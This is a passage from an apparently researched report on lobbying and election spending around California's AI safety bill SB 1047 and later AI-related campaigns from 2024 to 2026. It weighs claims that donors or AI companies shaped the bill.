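The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that openly opposed the bill, listed SB 1047 in all three quarters and paid two firms a total of $100,000 over that time. One, the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, listed the same ten bills in the second and third quarters, but its fee tripled from $15,000 to $45,000. Work against SB 1047 may account for part of the increase, but the list also includes both news bills, and lobbying usually intensifies near the end of a session. According to Lima-Strong, the group's funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, so adding its spending to theirs could count some of the same money twice.

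IBM isn't in the table, but it is the clearest documented case of a company taking SB 1047 to the Governor. California Target Book's *SB 892 Public contracts* lists a third-quarter payment of $28,000 to the firm Kahn, Soares & Conway, twice the $14,000 of the previous quarter. The firm lobbied the legislature on three bills for IBM, but SB 1047 was the only one it reported raising with the Governor's office. This documents an approach to the official who made the final decision, but a claim of influence would also need evidence of what IBM asked for and whether Newsom considered it.

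The same page shows that Microsoft listed SB 1047 among 15 bills in the third quarter. KQED reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the technology companies that lobbied against AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by AI systems. Many of the filings, including Microsoft's, list both bills. For some companies lobbying on AI in California in 2024, AB 2930 was probably the more pressing bill, because it would have applied to AI that businesses already used in areas such as hiring and housing, while SB 1047 covered models that few companies could afford to build.

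KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, some months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The timing fits better with a company reacting to a bill already under way than with the claim that OpenAI had been quietly arranging it, although a company can reach a legislator without hiring a registered lobbyist.

Andreessen Horowitz's spending is harder to assess. A secondary database lists $39,750 for the second quarter, but without the state filing, neither the amount nor any connection to SB 1047 is confirmed. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that the firm's campaign included a website urging voters to write to their representatives, and Lovely's *Lies and deception* reported that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Even if the figure is correct, it would not cover the whole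 campaign, because the quarter ended before the August amendments and the Governor's decision.

According to a later report, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each registered nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. If TechNet spent at a similar rate in 2024, it would have spent a few hundred thousand dollars that year across all its bills. The table omits this estimate because it is a guess based on another year's spending.

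Businesses less directly involved in the fight also listed SB 1047 in their disclosures, including Dropbox, Thomson Reuters, the education company Pearson, the software company Workday and an association of national advertisers. Some may only have been watching a bill that could affect their suppliers. Pluribus News reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals came out against the bill, and that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. That ratio measures how many people and groups each side could mobilise, but it can't be used to estimate their spending, since a letter costs little and one large employer can spend more than dozens of small ones.

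### Did one firm represent both sides?

A participant in an online discussion of AI lobbying claimed that several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the CAIS Action Fund in 2024. OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, which the Action Fund sponsored, so the claim, if true, would mean the two camps were less separate than they appeared. The participant did not name the firm, and the discussion was mainly about Washington.

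The claim that OpenAI and the Action Fund shared a lobbying firm in Sacramento is plausible but unconfirmed. It would be fairly easy to check, because lobbying firms in California list all their clients in their quarterly reports, but no report naming both has been identified. Federal records show that the Action Fund registered as its own lobbyist in September 2023. It evidently hired outside firms too, since the $501,237 of lobbying on its 2024 tax return is for services by people who were not its employees.

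Sharing a lobbying firm would also not by itself show that an AI company was secretly behind the sponsors. Lobbying firms usually serve many clients, and California Advisors worked for Amazon, Dropbox, CalChamber and the property website Zillow in the same quarter. If a firm represented OpenAI and the Action Fund only in Washington, it may not have worked on SB 1047 for either of them. A firm that represented both on SB 1047 in Sacramento would have had an obvious conflict once OpenAI came out against the bill. Only that arrangement would bear much on the accusation, and even then it would have to be backed by evidence that the firm passed on instructions or money.

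### Federal lobbying, for scale

Federal lobbying reports give a sense of how much the companies were prepared to spend, but they cover Congress and national agencies, so they cannot fill the gaps in the table. OpenAI spent $800,000 on federal lobbying in the first half of 2024, compared with $260,000 the previous year, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, which used data from the research group OpenSecrets. More than 550 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in those six months.

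Subtracting an organisation's federal lobbying from its yearly total does not give a reliable figure for its Sacramento spending, because the federal figures are too rough. ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes a database of federal filings, notes that lobbyists report federal payments to the nearest $10,000 and need not disclose the smallest ones. Some organisations also include state lobbying in their federal figures by mistake, so the subtraction could remove Sacramento spending too. The method would be especially unreliable for the CAIS Action Fund, whose total yearly bill for outside lobbyists was only about $500,000.

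### Lower and upper bounds

The reports put no useful lower bound on what either side spent on SB 1047. An organisation that listed the bill presumably spent some money on it, but that could be as little as the cost of a few hours of one lobbyist's time.

For the third quarter, Google's remaining $0.95 million, Amazon's $918,000 and Meta's $366,000 add up to about $2.2 million. That is the most the three companies could have spent on reported lobbying about SB 1047 that quarter, apart from the small uncertainty over what CCIA did with Google's money. The true amount was almost certainly much lower, because all three were lobbying on many other subjects. The total also counts Amazon as an opponent, which its filings do not establish. We can't calculate a similar limit for the whole industry until the totals for OpenAI, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and the main associations are confirmed.

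The Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, spent about $2.4 million in 2024, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists. The total is an upper limit on what it spent in Sacramento that year. No comparable figure is available for the other sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The closest comparable industry figure is the $421,179 in confirmed payments that Meta, Amazon, the Chamber of Progress and CalChamber made from January to September to outside firms that listed SB 1047. That is slightly less than the Action Fund paid its outside lobbyists over the whole year. Both sums include work on other matters, and the industry sum omits the companies' own lobbyists and any unconfirmed payments. The confirmed figures alone do not prove that the industry spent more on lobbying about the bill, but it probably did, since it had many more organisations at work and far larger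 budgets.

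## Campaign contributions and election spending from 2024 to 2026

Companies and donors report election spending in campaign finance filings, separately from lobbying. The best-documented payments from the months when SB 1047 was before the legislature and the Governor are a set of small cheques from Google. Both camps have since spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, too late to affect the bill.

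### Direct gifts, independent spending and money through nonprofits

A direct contribution goes to the candidate's own campaign, which must name all but its smallest donors. In races for Congress or the California legislature, each donor may give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election. A company may give its own money to candidates for California office but not to candidates for Congress, although its employees and its political action committee may give to congressional candidates.

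Independent spending pays for advertisements, mail or text messages about a candidate without the candidate's involvement. Most of the large sums go through super PACs, which can spend without limit because of the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Super PACs must name their donors. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) began to let them plan canvassing with campaigns, which made them less separate from candidates, as Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess* explains.

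A 501(c)(4) group can also give money to a super PAC, which then names only the group as its donor. Reporters call this "dark money". Because of such transfers, the same dollar can count as income for the nonprofit, income for the super PAC, and spending on an advertisement, so adding these totals together counts some money two or three times.

### Google's cheques of 13 September 2024

On 13 September 2024, Google gave a total of $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 state legislators and Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis, according to filings described by LAist. The average cheque was about $2,700. The total was more than a third of the $301,800 Google gave to state campaigns over the period LAist examined.

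The cheques came two weeks after the legislature adjourned, so the 39 legislators who received them could not vote on SB 1047 again unless they tried to override a veto. The date still looks suspicious at first, because the bill had reached Newsom four days earlier and he vetoed it 16 days later, but he was not among the recipients. If the money had anything to do with SB 1047, it was a reward for past conduct or an investment in goodwill. One recipient, Buffy Wicks, had just announced the news-funding deal with Google, so a critic could as easily read the cheques as thanks for that. Candidates also tend to want money in the September before an election.

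There is no known comparison of the recipients' names with the votes on SB 1047. In the final votes, 78 of the legislature's 120 members voted aye and 25 voted no, so 39 legislators picked at random would include about 25 supporters and 8 opponents. A recipient list close to that mix would suggest that Google did not choose recipients by their votes on the bill.

A list with 20 opponents would be hard to explain by chance, but it wouldn't show that money changed anyone's vote. Companies often give to legislators who already agree with them, and a legislator who was wary of regulating AI was probably wary of the news bills too. Companies also give to committee chairs and party leaders because of the offices they hold. A list that looked random wouldn't rule out Google's influence either, since a legislator can ask for a bill to be weakened in committee and then vote for the weaker version.

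### Donors with ties to Wiener and Newsom

The press report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) lists the San Francisco investor Ron Conway among the venture capitalists who fought SB 1047 and notes that he had supported both Governor Newsom and the bill's author, Scott Wiener. The amounts and dates of any gifts are unconfirmed. Conway's support didn't stop Wiener from writing the bill and defending it to the end, which is evidence against the idea that donors control politicians. Newsom vetoed the bill, as Conway wanted, but so many other people wanted a veto that it can't be attributed to Conway's support.

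*Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, calls Google a major donor to Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three California Democrats in Congress who criticised the bill. They had no vote on it, but their criticism may have influenced Newsom. Showing that Google influenced him this way would require evidence that its donations shaped their views and that their views shaped his.

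Any gifts to Wiener or Newsom in 2024 from the people who funded the bill's sponsors are also unconfirmed. In October 2025, when Wiener announced that he was running for Congress, the forum post *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* publicly appealed to such donors to fund his campaign because of his work on AI bills. Any money it raised was a response to SB 1047, so it could not have helped produce the bill.

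### Technology money in California's 2026 elections

In 2025 Meta put at least $65 million into two political committees, according to Freeman, a Newsmax writer citing Politico. The American Technology Excellence Project, which can operate in several states, received $45 million in September and had spent only about $329,000 by the end of the year. The other $20 million went to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, abbreviated "Meta California", a committee for state races. Meta set up both committees after complaining that California's legislators were advancing burdensome technology laws.

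Meta contributed $65 million to the committees, but they spent far less than that on California legislative races. Meta's California committee spent $2.6 million on five Democratic candidates, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree*. Its stated goal was to elect people receptive to AI innovation, so it had the most direct connection to AI policy of all the industry's committees in the state.

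Two other committees spent much more. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mainly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Together they accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races. They mostly backed moderate Democrats against candidates closer to the unions, and most of their candidates won. In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million in under two months to attack the labour leader Ada Briceño and promote a rival, Mark Pulido. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño did not reach the general election.

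Not all of this money should be counted as spending against AI regulation. Both committees told reporters that they were not advocating for any particular issue. They could be expected to say so whether or not it was true, but in Larsen's case there is some reason to believe it. He said that Grow California was meant to counter the power of organised labour. In October 2026 he called for a halt to new data centres until the state had more rules on AI, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another of his groups as an ally of the AI safety camp. Even so, Grow California spent millions against Jackie Elward, an Assembly candidate who wanted moratoriums on AI, so a donor's opinions on AI are a poor guide to what his committee does.

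Taxes are another likely motive. Jefferson Public Radio's *Billionaire blitz* (2026) links that year's spending by wealthy Silicon Valley figures, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, to proposals to tax billionaires. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, saw the spending on legislative races as an attempt by large technology companies to head off regulation. His explanation fits Meta's own committee well and California Leads fairly well, since both of California Leads' main donors had opposed SB 1047, but it fits Larsen's money poorly.

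### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

The industry spent on federal elections mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. It supports candidates in both parties who oppose what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws. Gage's guide lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had fought SB 1047, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Conway also gave. OpenAI has said it is independent of the network.

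The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's federal filing shows $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network's own figure had passed $140 million by April 2026. Pledges may explain some of the gap between the network's figures and the filing, since other accounts describe these sums as commitments.

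The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.3 million against him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a summary of CNBC's count of federal filings. The advertisements mostly attacked his character. Some mentioned that FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to help elect Bores to the state legislature in 2022. Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

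Leading the Future can claim some credit for Bores's four-point loss, but the groups supporting him had more money. A super PAC backed by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, spent about $15 million on his behalf. Another group, Dream NYC, whose largest donors included an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, had added more than $1.7 million by late June. The result doesn't show whether Bores would have won without the $8.3 million of attacks, or lost by more without the outside support.

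The campaign also hurt the network's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Conway announced in October that he would not give again. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, but many were running in safe seats, so the success rate is weak evidence of its power.

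The network's support also did not guarantee that politicians would agree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed. This makes it seem unlikely that Google's $2,700 cheques secured any politician's position on AI in 2024.

### Public First Action and Anthropic's gift

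The safety camp's main political group, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) linked to a nonpartisan, a Democratic and a Republican super PAC. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave it $20 million on the condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. That April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic's gift could not have paid for that, so the money must have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit has not named.

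The condition limits less than it appears to. Anthropic's money could pay for staff, polling and public education, leaving donors who might otherwise have covered those costs free to fund elections. The condition as reported also doesn't mention state elections. Anthropic later gave more. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Public First Action's fundraising at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. It is unclear whether Anthropic's second $20 million came with the same condition. The other $40 million came from donors the nonprofit doesn't have to name, so the $5.5 million appears to be an early and very incomplete count.

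A few people gave directly to the super PACs, and their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Transformer links others to effective altruism and to AI safety circles around San Francisco. It doesn't name Tallinn or Moskovitz, the most important donors to SB 1047's sponsor and its affiliated charity, though either could have given to the nonprofit without public disclosure.

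The industry's network was somewhat more open about its donors than the safety network. Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors, whereas the safety network put much of its money through a group that can keep its donors secret. But Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, that doesn't disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this breaks federal disclosure rules.

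Anthropic's role in 2026 gives critics a stronger case than they had in 2024 that an AI company is paying for the campaign to regulate AI. But a 2026 contribution is not evidence of what Anthropic wanted from SB 1047, which Wiener introduced two years earlier.

### Wiener's election to Congress

Public First Action also supported Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, when he ran for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Zhou's (2026) *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* reports that it put "another $3 million" behind him in October 2026, which implies earlier spending. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a $3 million transfer to a committee supporting Wiener, presumably the same money.

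His opponent was Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors who had union support and Pelosi's endorsement. Wiener's own campaign raised more than $4.5 million between January 2023 and June 2026, compared with nearly $1.1 million for hers, according to JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi*. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found from campaign filings that at least $18 million was spent to elect Wiener and $5 million to elect Chan, including spending by outside groups. The $3 million from Public First Action was therefore about a sixth of the total spent to elect Wiener, and he would have had far more money than Chan without it.

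Chan conceded on 4 November. Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. He had held elected office since 2010 and had written more than 100 laws, on subjects including housing and health care, so AI was only part of his appeal to voters and donors. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reports that some wealthy technology leaders also backed him.

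Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic* reported that Chan's spokesman called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI" during the campaign. He was reacting to a satirical chatbot that Wiener's team had built with Anthropic's technology. In 2024, Wiener's critics had usually complained that he was hurting AI companies. The new charge has some basis, because Anthropic paid for half of Public First Action's budget. But the known money came after the bills. Donors often reward a politician for what he has already done, and such a reward would show that they liked SB 1047 without showing that he wrote it for them.

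Even so, Wiener may have expected support of this kind when he introduced the bill. Bankman-Fried's spending in 2022 had shown that donors worried about AI would spend money on elections. However, there is no record of a promise to him, and in early 2024 he had reason to expect that the bill would make him enemies among San Francisco's richest donors.

### Comparing the sums

The table separates money by year and type. "Unconfirmed" means no amount has been traced to a filing or a reliable count. The table omits Grow California because its main donor does not fit either camp.

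| Year | Type of money | Companies and investors seeking lighter AI rules | Groups seeking stricter AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Direct contributions to state candidates | Google: $107,500 on 13 September | Unconfirmed |
| 2024 | Independent spending on California legislative races | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Payments into super PACs and similar committees | Meta's two committees: $65 million. Leading the Future's main committee: $50.3 million | Unconfirmed |
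| 2026 | Independent spending on California legislative races | California Leads: $17 million. Meta's California committee: $2.6 million | Unconfirmed |
| 2025–2026 | Independent spending on federal races | $27.9 million to $34 million | $39 million to $44.4 million |
| 2025–2026 | Donations to 501(c)(4) groups | Build American AI: unconfirmed | Public First Action: $80 million, including $40 million from Anthropic |

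The federal ranges come from two counts. CNBC's, which runs to 20 October 2026, gives about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards. Gage's, from Transformer's tracker on 6 November, gives $27.9 million and $44.4 million. Gage's industry figure is lower despite the later date, so the two counts must classify some committees or payments differently. The networks' overall spending was higher, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by its own figures, more than $63 million for Public First. By each of these measures, the safety camp spent more in the federal elections, although some of the money counted toward its total came from groups mainly concerned about the industry's power.

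The table has no row that allows the same kind of spending to be compared between 2024 and 2026. Google's cheques were direct gifts subject to a legal limit, while most of the millions spent later went to committees with no limit. Showing that the industry's election spending grew a hundredfold would require a figure for its independent spending on California races in 2024.

The tens of millions of dollars these companies put into stopping AI regulation in 2026 suggest that they also cared about it in 2024, since Meta, Google, Andreessen and Conway were on the same side both times. The later sums don't show that they spent money in 2024 that nobody has found. In September 2024 the opponents needed Newsom to veto one bill, and elections are a slow and expensive way to get a veto. By the autumn of 2025 they faced AI bills in several states, and Newsom had just signed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt,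 so paying to change who sat in the legislature had become a more sensible use of money.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told the Los Angeles Times that the AI super PACs were following the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on the 2024 elections, held five weeks after the veto. The AI companies had grown much richer since then, so they could afford to try the same thing.

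The fight over SB 1047 may have contributed to the later spending. The forum post that asked readers to fund Wiener acknowledges that supporters of AI safety disagree over whether the bill did more harm than good by galvanising large technology companies. Its author leans towards thinking that the bill did more good, partly because its provisions influenced later proposals such as the RAISE Act.

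## The accusation that donors or leading AI companies wrote the bill for themselves

Some opponents of SB 1047 said effective-altruist donors had funded the groups that wrote it, others said the leading AI companies wanted the bill as a barrier against startups, and some said both.

### The case against the effective altruists

Dean Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* made the fullest case that effective altruists were behind the bill. Ball writes about AI policy, and the technology site Pirate Wires published his essay shortly before the legislature's last votes. He argued that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators felt they had to act but had little idea how. Almost every group then working on AI policy drew its staff and money largely from effective altruism, so legislators who looked for advice heard mainly from people who feared a catastrophe.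 The U.S. Senate later consulted more than 150 people, including startup founders, investors and academics, and came away less keen on strict rules, but Sacramento did nothing similar. Wiener turned to CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, who in Ball's words drafted the bill "in all but name".

Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* made much the same argument that August. It named Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as the movement's backers and claimed that CAIS had swayed lawmakers while mainstream experts were busy with their own work.

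Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, made the same charge. He replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of effective-altruist organisations that supported SB 1047, including some that Tallinn funded, according to Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The list had some basis, since Tallinn was the CAIS Action Fund's largest publicly named donor, but it covered only the bill's effective-altruist supporters. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August that the bill's supporters included SEIU, one of the country's largest unions, the Latino Community Foundation, and the AI startups Imbue and Notion.

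Tan also had a practical objection, that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect" on AI in California, according to GovTech's *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. He and Y Combinator nevertheless invited Wiener to speak at their headquarters in July, where the AI researcher Andrew Ng criticised the bill. Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed with Wiener.

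Ball's essay also offers an explanation that doesn't involve donors. He thought Wiener and his colleagues saw themselves as the country's only grown-ups on technology regulation. Wiener more or less agreed, telling Bloomberg TV that Congress had a very poor record of regulating technology and that California should lead (Fortune, 2024). He had already written the state's net neutrality law in 2018, well before CAIS existed.

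### Who drafted what

Wiener described the bill's origins on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). People he trusted in San Francisco, including AI lab employees and startup founders, asked to talk to him about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where he heard that only non-binding pledges held the labs to safe behaviour. He said SB 1047 resulted from those conversations.

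Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, added that someone once asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She later heard that the senator had taken her words to heart. Both stories suggest that the movement's ideas reached Wiener socially, through people he met in his own district. Neither man mentioned donors, though neither had any reason to.

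In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which announces what a legislator plans to propose and cannot move through the normal process in that form. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the proposal would have required developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous capabilities and tell the state how they would respond to warning signs. Developers would have faced strong liability for foreseeable harm. It would also have required large cloud providers to identify their customers and the state to create CalCompute. The amount of computing power used to develop a model would have determined whether the rules applied. Most of the main parts of SB 1047 were therefore public five months before Wiener introduced it.

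SB 294 looks like strong evidence that the idea was Wiener's own, but CAIS could have advised on that intent bill too if Calvin is right that Wiener's inquiries helped to prompt the Action Fund's creation that July. The press release names a different adviser, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It quotes the centre's founder, Paul Christiano, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, another research group. Both belong to the research community that effective-altruist donors support, and both praised the proposal. The release also quotes a venture investor, Roy Bahat of Bloomberg Beta, welcoming California's interest in regulating AI.

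According to Calvin, after Wiener published the intent bill, he asked the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice to help turn it into detailed legislation. In a podcast interview that May, which Pirate Wires quoted, Calvin described the Action Fund's role as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decision on everything in the bill. In August he told 80,000 Hours that Wiener was "just very deeply in the details".

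Alexander's version doesn't quite match this order of events. He credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute and supposes that someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups'. But CalCompute was already in SB 294. Either Economic Security was involved in the bill before the time when Calvin says Wiener approached it, or Alexander, who relied on anonymous sources, was mistaken. According to the press release, CalCompute builds on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

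No published draft shows which sentences came from the sponsors and which from Wiener's staff, but the sponsors probably wrote much of the technical detail. Alexander says the bill "owes much of its specifics" to them, and Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credits Hendrycks with a big role in drafting it. Ball was probably close to the truth about who wrote the details. He was less persuasive in treating Wiener as the movement's mouthpiece, because Wiener had set out the framework himself and later accepted changes that weakened the bill.

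The bill also lacked measures that many people on the sponsors' side wanted. Calvin's examples were licences for AI developers, strict liability (which applies even to a developer who took every reasonable precaution) and government testing of models. Ball himself reported that CAIS had recently proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047's compute threshold was a thousand times higher. A sponsor may ask for less than it wants to get a bill passed, so the gap shows that CAIS compromised, but not who made it do so.

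Wiener and the bill's opponents agree that the industry wasn't paying attention in 2023, and they are probably right. Wiener said he sent the intent bill to venture capitalists and senior technology executives for comment and got very little feedback. He also said that before introducing SB 1047, he sent a draft to several people who later opposed it, and that some of them told him it looked reasonable. He wouldn't name them, so nobody else can check this. Among the opponents, Ball wrote that the safety groups were the only ones who showed up, and Reason wrote that the industry had little reason to engage with legislators before SB 1047.

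Effective altruists had a lot of influence at the start, largely because they had little competition for Wiener's attention. Donors were partly responsible for that, since their grants paid people to work on AI policy before most companies thought a state bill was worth their time. Effective altruists had lost this advantage by the summer of 2024.

### The housing grants

Ball claimed that Wiener's ties to effective altruism began years before SB 1047, through housing policy. Wiener is a leading legislator in the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to YIMBY efforts by late 2023. It had given $500,000 to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that Newsom signed in 2021. In Ball's view, this long relationship explains why Wiener took effective altruism's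 position on AI.

The money went to a nonprofit that wanted the same housing laws as Wiener, and Ball doesn't claim that any of it went to Wiener or his campaigns. A funder that supports building homes would naturally support groups that work with the state's best-known housing legislator. Ball infers from the grants that lines of communication were open, which is plausible, but he doesn't name anyone from the housing work who introduced Wiener to CAIS or talked to him about AI. Wiener says he learned about AI from lab employees and founders in San Francisco.

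The grants may have made Wiener more willing to trust people connected to Open Philanthropy. But if that counts as a tie, he had similar ties to opponents such as Ron Conway. He also told Scaling Laws that he had lost supporters over the bill.

### Conviction and financial gain

Most of the evidence about the donors and sponsors fits the view that they acted out of conviction. CAIS was warning about extinction from AI before there was a California bill to profit from. After the veto, even Ball called the AI safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted. He thought its members were wrong and too powerful. That is a reasonable complaint about a movement with rich donors, but it is not an accusation of greed.

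Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part, so both men could have gained if SB 1047 had made it harder to compete with the company. This is the best argument that the donors had financial as well as moral motives, and critics made surprisingly little use of it. But the bill would have put legal duties on Anthropic too, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the regulation premature in June 2024. There is also no record of either investor asking for any provision of the bill.

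Ball also suggested that people who help write a law can gain from it because they are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. That might have been a concern while the bill included the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed AI safety experts, but the Action Fund kept supporting the bill after Wiener removed the division.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific accusation of financial gain concerned Hendrycks. While the Action Fund was promoting SB 1047, he was a co-founder of Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company that had not yet been announced. On 2 July 2024 he testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. It is unclear whether he told the committee about his stake.

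Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July. Its first products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. People on X soon asked whether Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill's outside audits. He replied the next day that the audits would check whether a company had done what it said it did, much as an accounting firm would, not whether its safety testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan did not intend to offer these audits.

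Brandon Gorrell (2024) then made the case against him at length in the Pirate Wires article *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*. One copy of the article is dated 19 June, and another, from Pirate Wires (2024), is dated 19 July. The July date must be right, because the article discusses Hendrycks's testimony of 2 July and says that Gray Swan had launched that Tuesday.

Gorrell argued that Hendrycks's answer missed the point because Hendrycks could profit from the bill even if Gray Swan never audited anyone. An accounting firm can only audit a company's safety testing if the company has done some, and the company might buy Gray Swan's Shade to do it. Gorrell also thought Gray Swan could gain a great deal of power if its tools came to define what counted as a safe model.

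On 25 July the company answered in a statement on its website (Gray Swan, 2024). It said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor or design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It described its business model as independent of the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

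The denial is a stronger response to the charge about audits than to Gorrell. A company that sells testing tools to AI developers would probably gain some customers if the state required testing, whatever its products were designed for. But Gray Swan didn't depend on the bill for customers. Pirate Wires reported that it had already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government.

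Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan gave him a conflict of interest, at least on paper, until late July. He gave up the stake only after critics had publicised it, but that was still two months before the veto and long before the annual audits would have begun in 2026. Someone who had helped write the bill to increase Gray Swan's profits would have had a strong reason to keep his shares. Giving them up doesn't excuse his promoting the bill while he held them.

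### xAI and Elon Musk

Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from its founding in 2023. Goldman reported that xAI paid him $1 a year and that he held no equity in the company. An early version of Alexander's post credited Hendrycks with giving away about $20 million in equity over the conflict-of-interest complaints. According to a footnote added later as a correction, the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

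Musk came out in favour of SB 1047 in late August 2024. This gave the bill's critics a better link between a sponsor and an AI company than any they had found at OpenAI or Google, because Hendrycks, the president of the CAIS Action Fund, was advising Musk's company, xAI. But Wiener had already made his main concessions by then, and no record shows xAI asking for any part of the text. Alexander thought Hendrycks had probably persuaded Musk to support the bill, in which case the sponsor influenced the company.

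Musk's motives are hard to know. He had worried publicly about AI for years, and he was suing OpenAI, so he may have welcomed a law that OpenAI disliked. But xAI was training very large models too and would have faced the same duties.

### Did the leading AI companies want the bill?

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the strongest version of the other accusation in an interview with his own firm's publication, a16z. He said that large technology companies would use their many lawyers and lobbyists to shape the bill's definitions to their advantage, while startups would have to leave the state and open-source researchers would face crushing legal risks. He called this "blatant regulatory capture". Y Combinator made a milder objection in its letter, which did not amount to an accusation of capture. It wrote that the bill could "inadvertently" harm the state's technology economy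 and undermine competition, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

People had some reason to be suspicious. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate AI, and Goldman noted that many observers saw this as an attempt to get rules that suited OpenAI. If the large companies wanted SB 1047 for the same reason, they should have welcomed it. The table shows what they said or did instead. "Unconfirmed" means no public position was found.

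| Company | June–July 2024 | August–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Opposed by 21 August, preferring federal rules |
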